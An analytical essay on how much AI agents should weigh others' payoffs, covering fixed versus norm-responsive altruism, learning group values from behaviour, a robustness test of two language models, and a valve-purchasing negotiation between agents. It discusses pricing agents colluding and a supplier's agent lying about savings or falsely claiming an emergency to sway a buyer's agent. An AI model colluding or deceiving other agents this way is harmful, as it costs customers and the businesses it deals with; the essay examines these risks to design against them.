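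The general preference can also be a bad one. When effort harmed the partner in 90% of the games, the preference that evolved led to almost the lowest total payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement-learning agents that train together may develop altruism or spite in a similar way, since engineers often penalise complexity. A designer who wants a fixed concern therefore has reason to choose it directly rather than let the mix of training tasks determine it.

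### The case for a responsive concern

People expect a trader to bargain, a parent to give without keeping track, and a passer-by to help after an accident. An agent that treats everyone the same in all three situations will seem too soft as a trader or too cold as a parent or passer-by.

Some cooperation is also harmful. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that firms should usually compete on price and that pricing algorithms may learn to collude instead. Suppose two sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means keeping the price high, which costs a seller 1 and gives its rival 3. If both sellers have altruism weights above 1/3, both will keep their prices high, at their customers' expense.

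A defender of fixed concern can reply that the designer forgot to count the customers. If a high price costs them $L$ and the weight applies to them too, the seller's utility changes by

$$-1 + 3w - Lw,$$

which is negative for every positive $w$ when $L$ is at least 3. That reply is correct, but it requires the agent to know roughly what customers lose. A rule against coordinating prices with competitors requires no such estimate.

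Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go further and explain human conduct without any utility function. They think people's behaviour fits the answers to three questions, whether or not people ask them consciously. The questions, borrowed from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, are "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?"

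One account models a person as a memory combined with a predictor that works like a language model. To make a decision, the person recalls relevant memories, adds what they can see, and predicts what comes next. If Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple, so she does. When she recalls a memory often, it gradually changes the predictor, which is how a rule becomes a habit. Other people's approval and disapproval teach her what is appropriate. On this account, if a player in the dictator game gives money when the only alternative is keeping it, but not when they could also take money from the other player, they have recognised two different kinds of situation.

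Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can explain anything a utility theory can. If the predictor is good enough and someone tells it that the goal of a game is to maximise a certain number, it will predict the move that maximises that number. They consider their theory simpler because it doesn't need a reward function and it explains where tastes come from. For example, someone who remembers many happy evenings of folk music concludes that they are the kind of person who likes folk music.

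The claim to simplicity is doubtful. A theory that can reproduce the behaviour of every utility maximiser rules out no more behaviour than utility theory does, and the predictor has to contain whatever the reward function would have contained. Leibo and colleagues also assume that the predictor's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences", which is much of what defenders of a fixed concern want.

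Their advice to designers does not depend on settling that argument. They propose that communities and app developers adapt a shared model to their own norms, while the company that supplies the model remains responsible for basic safety and legal limits. The same model could joke in a comedy-writing app and stay serious in a technical-support app, because users accept an app's norms when they choose to open it.

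Norms can be unjust, however. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and co-authors showing that women do more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work, partly because people ask them more often. An agent that learned this norm would also give women more of these tasks. A chatbot also often lacks information about who is using it and why. If it has to infer its situation from the prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses which norm it follows. Leibo and colleagues expect agents with more information about their context to be harder to manipulate, but that surely depends on who supplies the information.

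### Learning a group's concern by watching it

Instead of writing norms down, a designer can have an agent infer them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches people act and looks for a reward function that would make their actions sensible. The agent then maximises that function.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Culturally-attuned AI* to learn how altruistic two groups of Americans were. They had 190 White and 110 Latino participants play a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to cook onion soups and earned 10 points for each one delivered. Another player, in fact a bot, worked in a kitchen where the onions were much further from the stove. Participants could put onions on a bridge for the other player, but this took time away from their own cooking.

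In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers trained one agent on each group's first-round behaviour. The agent trained on Latino participants put a higher value on sharing, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White participants. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that this difference persisted in six new kitchen layouts that made sharing easier or harder. The later version also reports that the learning carried over to a new task.

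The experiment shows that a program can pick up a difference in average behaviour. But the program may also have learned people's reactions to the experiment's setup as if they were values. The bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge without an onion, and the kitchens were plainly unfair. The program's input was 18 numbers describing the game, such as the player's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge, and none of them recorded the calls for help. If people shared because someone kept asking, the program could only treat the sharing as a sign that they valued having onions on the bridge, and the agent would go on sharing where nobody had asked.

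Participants' behaviour depended on more than a constant taste for sharing. In the second round they worked in the worse kitchen, where half of them received help. Those who were helped shared significantly more in the third round, while the others hardly changed. The difference between the two groups of Americans was statistically significant only in the first round. An agent trained on the third round could therefore have learned a different "cultural value" from the same people.

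A group's average is also a poor predictor of how much any one member shares. Ethnicity, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. To find out whether an agent has learned a value or a reaction to the set-up, researchers would have to keep the payoffs from sharing the same and change something else, such as whether the other player asks for help.

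### Selective robustness as a shared test

In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) propose a test of this kind for language models. An agent is selectively robust if it behaves the same when only the presentation changes, and changes its behaviour in a direction researchers specified in advance when the social situation changes. An agent that always makes the same choice meets the first condition but fails the test because it doesn't respond to the social situation.

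In their experiment, a language model manages emergency supplies for Hospital A and chooses whether to transfer a batch to Hospital B or keep it. The manager of Hospital B faces the same choice at the same time. Each hospital gets 3 points if both transfer and 1 if both keep their supplies. If only one transfers, that hospital gets 0 and the other gets 5.

The payoffs are identical in two social worlds. In the regional world, one arrangement covers both hospitals' supplies, while in the local world each hospital has its own arrangement. The researchers expected more transfers in the regional world. They wrote every prompt in four forms: plain prose, a bullet list, a table of fields and values, and reworded prose.

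They also varied the background information. The minimal prompt included only the task and the world. The others added irrelevant office details, general facts about the manager's job, a description of how the shortage procedure applied to the decision, or a statement that the manager's role required following that procedure. No version specified which action to take. The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, ten times on each of the 40 prompts.

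In the table, surface sensitivity is the average difference in the probability of a transfer between plain prose and the other three forms (lower is better). World response is the probability of a transfer in the regional world minus the probability in the local one. All figures are in percentage points.

| Background information | Sol: surface sensitivity | Sol: world response | Terra: surface sensitivity | Terra: world response |
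|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Irrelevant details | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| General facts about the job | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| How the procedure applies | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| The role requires following it | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

Both models became much more responsive to the world when the prompt explained how the procedure applied to the decision, and Sol also became much less sensitive to presentation. Adding more text did not help by itself.

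A designer who looked only at Terra's averages would miss one very large failure. In the local world, when the prompt stated that the role required following the local procedure, Terra transferred the supplies with a probability of 0.9% or less in three of the surface forms. With the reworded prose, the probability was 89.9%. The rewording changed little except word order. One sentence, for instance, began with the phrase about managing the batch instead of ending with it. Nearly all of Terra's 15-point surface sensitivity in that row comes from this one version of the prompt.

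Defenders of fixed and responsive concern can both use this test, because both want an agent to ignore rewording. They disagree about which changes in the social situation should matter. Someone who wants a fixed altruism weight can require the agent to respond when the payoffs change, but not when only the institutions do. Someone who wants a responsive agent can instead require it to transfer more under a shared arrangement. If they write down these requirements before the test, they can reduce their disagreement to a fairly short list.

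Even a strong response to the world doesn't prove that the agent's concern has changed, because its expectations may have changed instead. If the other hospital transfers, an agent that transfers gives up 2 points and the other gains 3, so transferring requires an altruism weight of at least 2/3. If the other hospital keeps its supplies, the agent gives up 1 point and the other gains 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. An altruist with a weight of 1/2 who expects more transfers in the regional world should therefore transfer less there, but Sol transferred more. An agent that dislikes being ahead, with a weight $B$ of at least 0.4 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, transfers when it expects the other to transfer and keeps its supplies otherwise. If this agent expected more transfers in the regional world, it would transfer more there, as Sol did, without any change in its preferences.

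Greiche and colleagues present the experiment as a pilot. It covers one decision and two models from the same family, which had to answer without reasoning first. Nobody outside the research team checked that the four surface forms meant the same thing. The more helpful prompts also repeated the difference between the two worlds, which may have made it more noticeable. No people made the same choices, so we don't know whether a response of 92 points is sensible or exaggerated.

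### A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent is buying valves from a supplier's AI agent. After the agents agree on a price, the supplier's agent asks for two more weeks to deliver. The delay would cost the manufacturer $1,000 and save the supplier $3,000.

Whatever the purchasing agent cares about, it should predict the supplier from its own earlier purchases, not from weights measured in dictator games.

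A designer who prefers a fixed concern might give the supplier's payoff a weight of 0.2. The manufacturer's agent then never gives away money on the price, because it values each dollar the supplier gains at only 20 cents. It grants a delay if the supplier saves at least five times what the manufacturer loses. It values a saving of $3,000 at $600, so it refuses. Calling the supplier a "partner" doesn't change this calculation, but the supplier's agent can change it by lying about the figures. If it claims that the delay would save $8,000, the manufacturer's agent values that at $1,600 and agrees. The designer could have the manufacturer's agent ask for proof, or for $1,000 in compensation. A supplier that has to pay for the delay has no reason to exaggerate, and one that would save $3,000 will still accept.

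A designer who prefers a responsive concern might use Krupka and Weber's formula, with appropriateness ratings from −1 to 1 and a value of $2,000 per point. Suppose that in an ordinary week people rate granting the delay at 0.3 and refusing it at 0.1. The difference is worth only $400, so the agent refuses. After a flood at the supplier's factory, the ratings might be 0.9 and −0.8. The difference is then worth $3,400, so the agent grants the delay even though the costs and savings haven't changed. The supplier's agent therefore has a strong incentive to describe a staff shortage as an emergency. Recipients in one dictator experiment similarly chose the instructions that were likely to earn them the most. The purchasing agent should take its description of the situation from sources the supplier doesn't control, such as a weather service or an employee of the manufacturer.

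Neither formula reliably prevents price-fixing. Suppose another buyer's agent proposes that all buyers refuse to pay above a certain price, which would save the manufacturer $5,000, save the other buyers $10,000, and cost suppliers $15,000. An agent that gives everyone else's payoffs a weight of 0.2 values this at 5,000 + 2,000 − 3,000, or $4,000, and joins. An agent that follows norms also joins, even if joining is rated −1 and refusing 0.9, because the difference in ratings is worth $3,800, less than the $5,000 gain. Both designs need a separate rule that forbids such agreements regardless of their value.

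The two designers could then write down what they expect before testing.

| Change to the request | Fixed weight | Responsive norms |
|---|---|---|
| The same facts appear in a list instead of a paragraph | Refuse | Refuse |
| The supplier's agent calls an ordinary delay an emergency | Refuse | Refuse |
| A weather service confirms a flood, with the same costs and savings | Refuse | Grant |
| Documents show that the supplier would save $8,000 | Grant | Refuse, unless the norm depends on the amount |
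| Another buyer's agent proposes fixing prices | Refuse, under the separate rule | Refuse, under the separate rule |

Many manufacturers would probably want both the flood and the larger saving to count, which suggests a mixed design. *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, 2025) describes agents that have a stable social value orientation but sometimes depart from it depending on how recent negotiations went. They become more passive and averse to inequality after good results, and more spiteful after bad ones. In simulated negotiations, these agents produced less inequality than agents that always followed their orientation. But a supplier that understood the mechanism could let the purchasing agent win several small deals to make it more passive before a large one. The supplier would also exploit a purchasing agent that was always generous, much as students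 broke more of their agreements with selfless agents than with fair ones.

Collins also proposes giving agents a responsibility to help when they would give up little and risk little by doing so. In a simulation where agents had to gather resources to survive, agents that penalised themselves for failing to help in such cases learned to cooperate with less experience than ordinary learning agents. The researchers had to define when an agent should help in that particular environment, and a manufacturer would have to do the same for its own agent. It might let the agent grant any delay that costs less than $100, up to 20 times a year. The agent could then grant small favours without judging whether the supplier's story is true, and a supplier that abused the rule would cost the manufacturer less than $2,000 a year.
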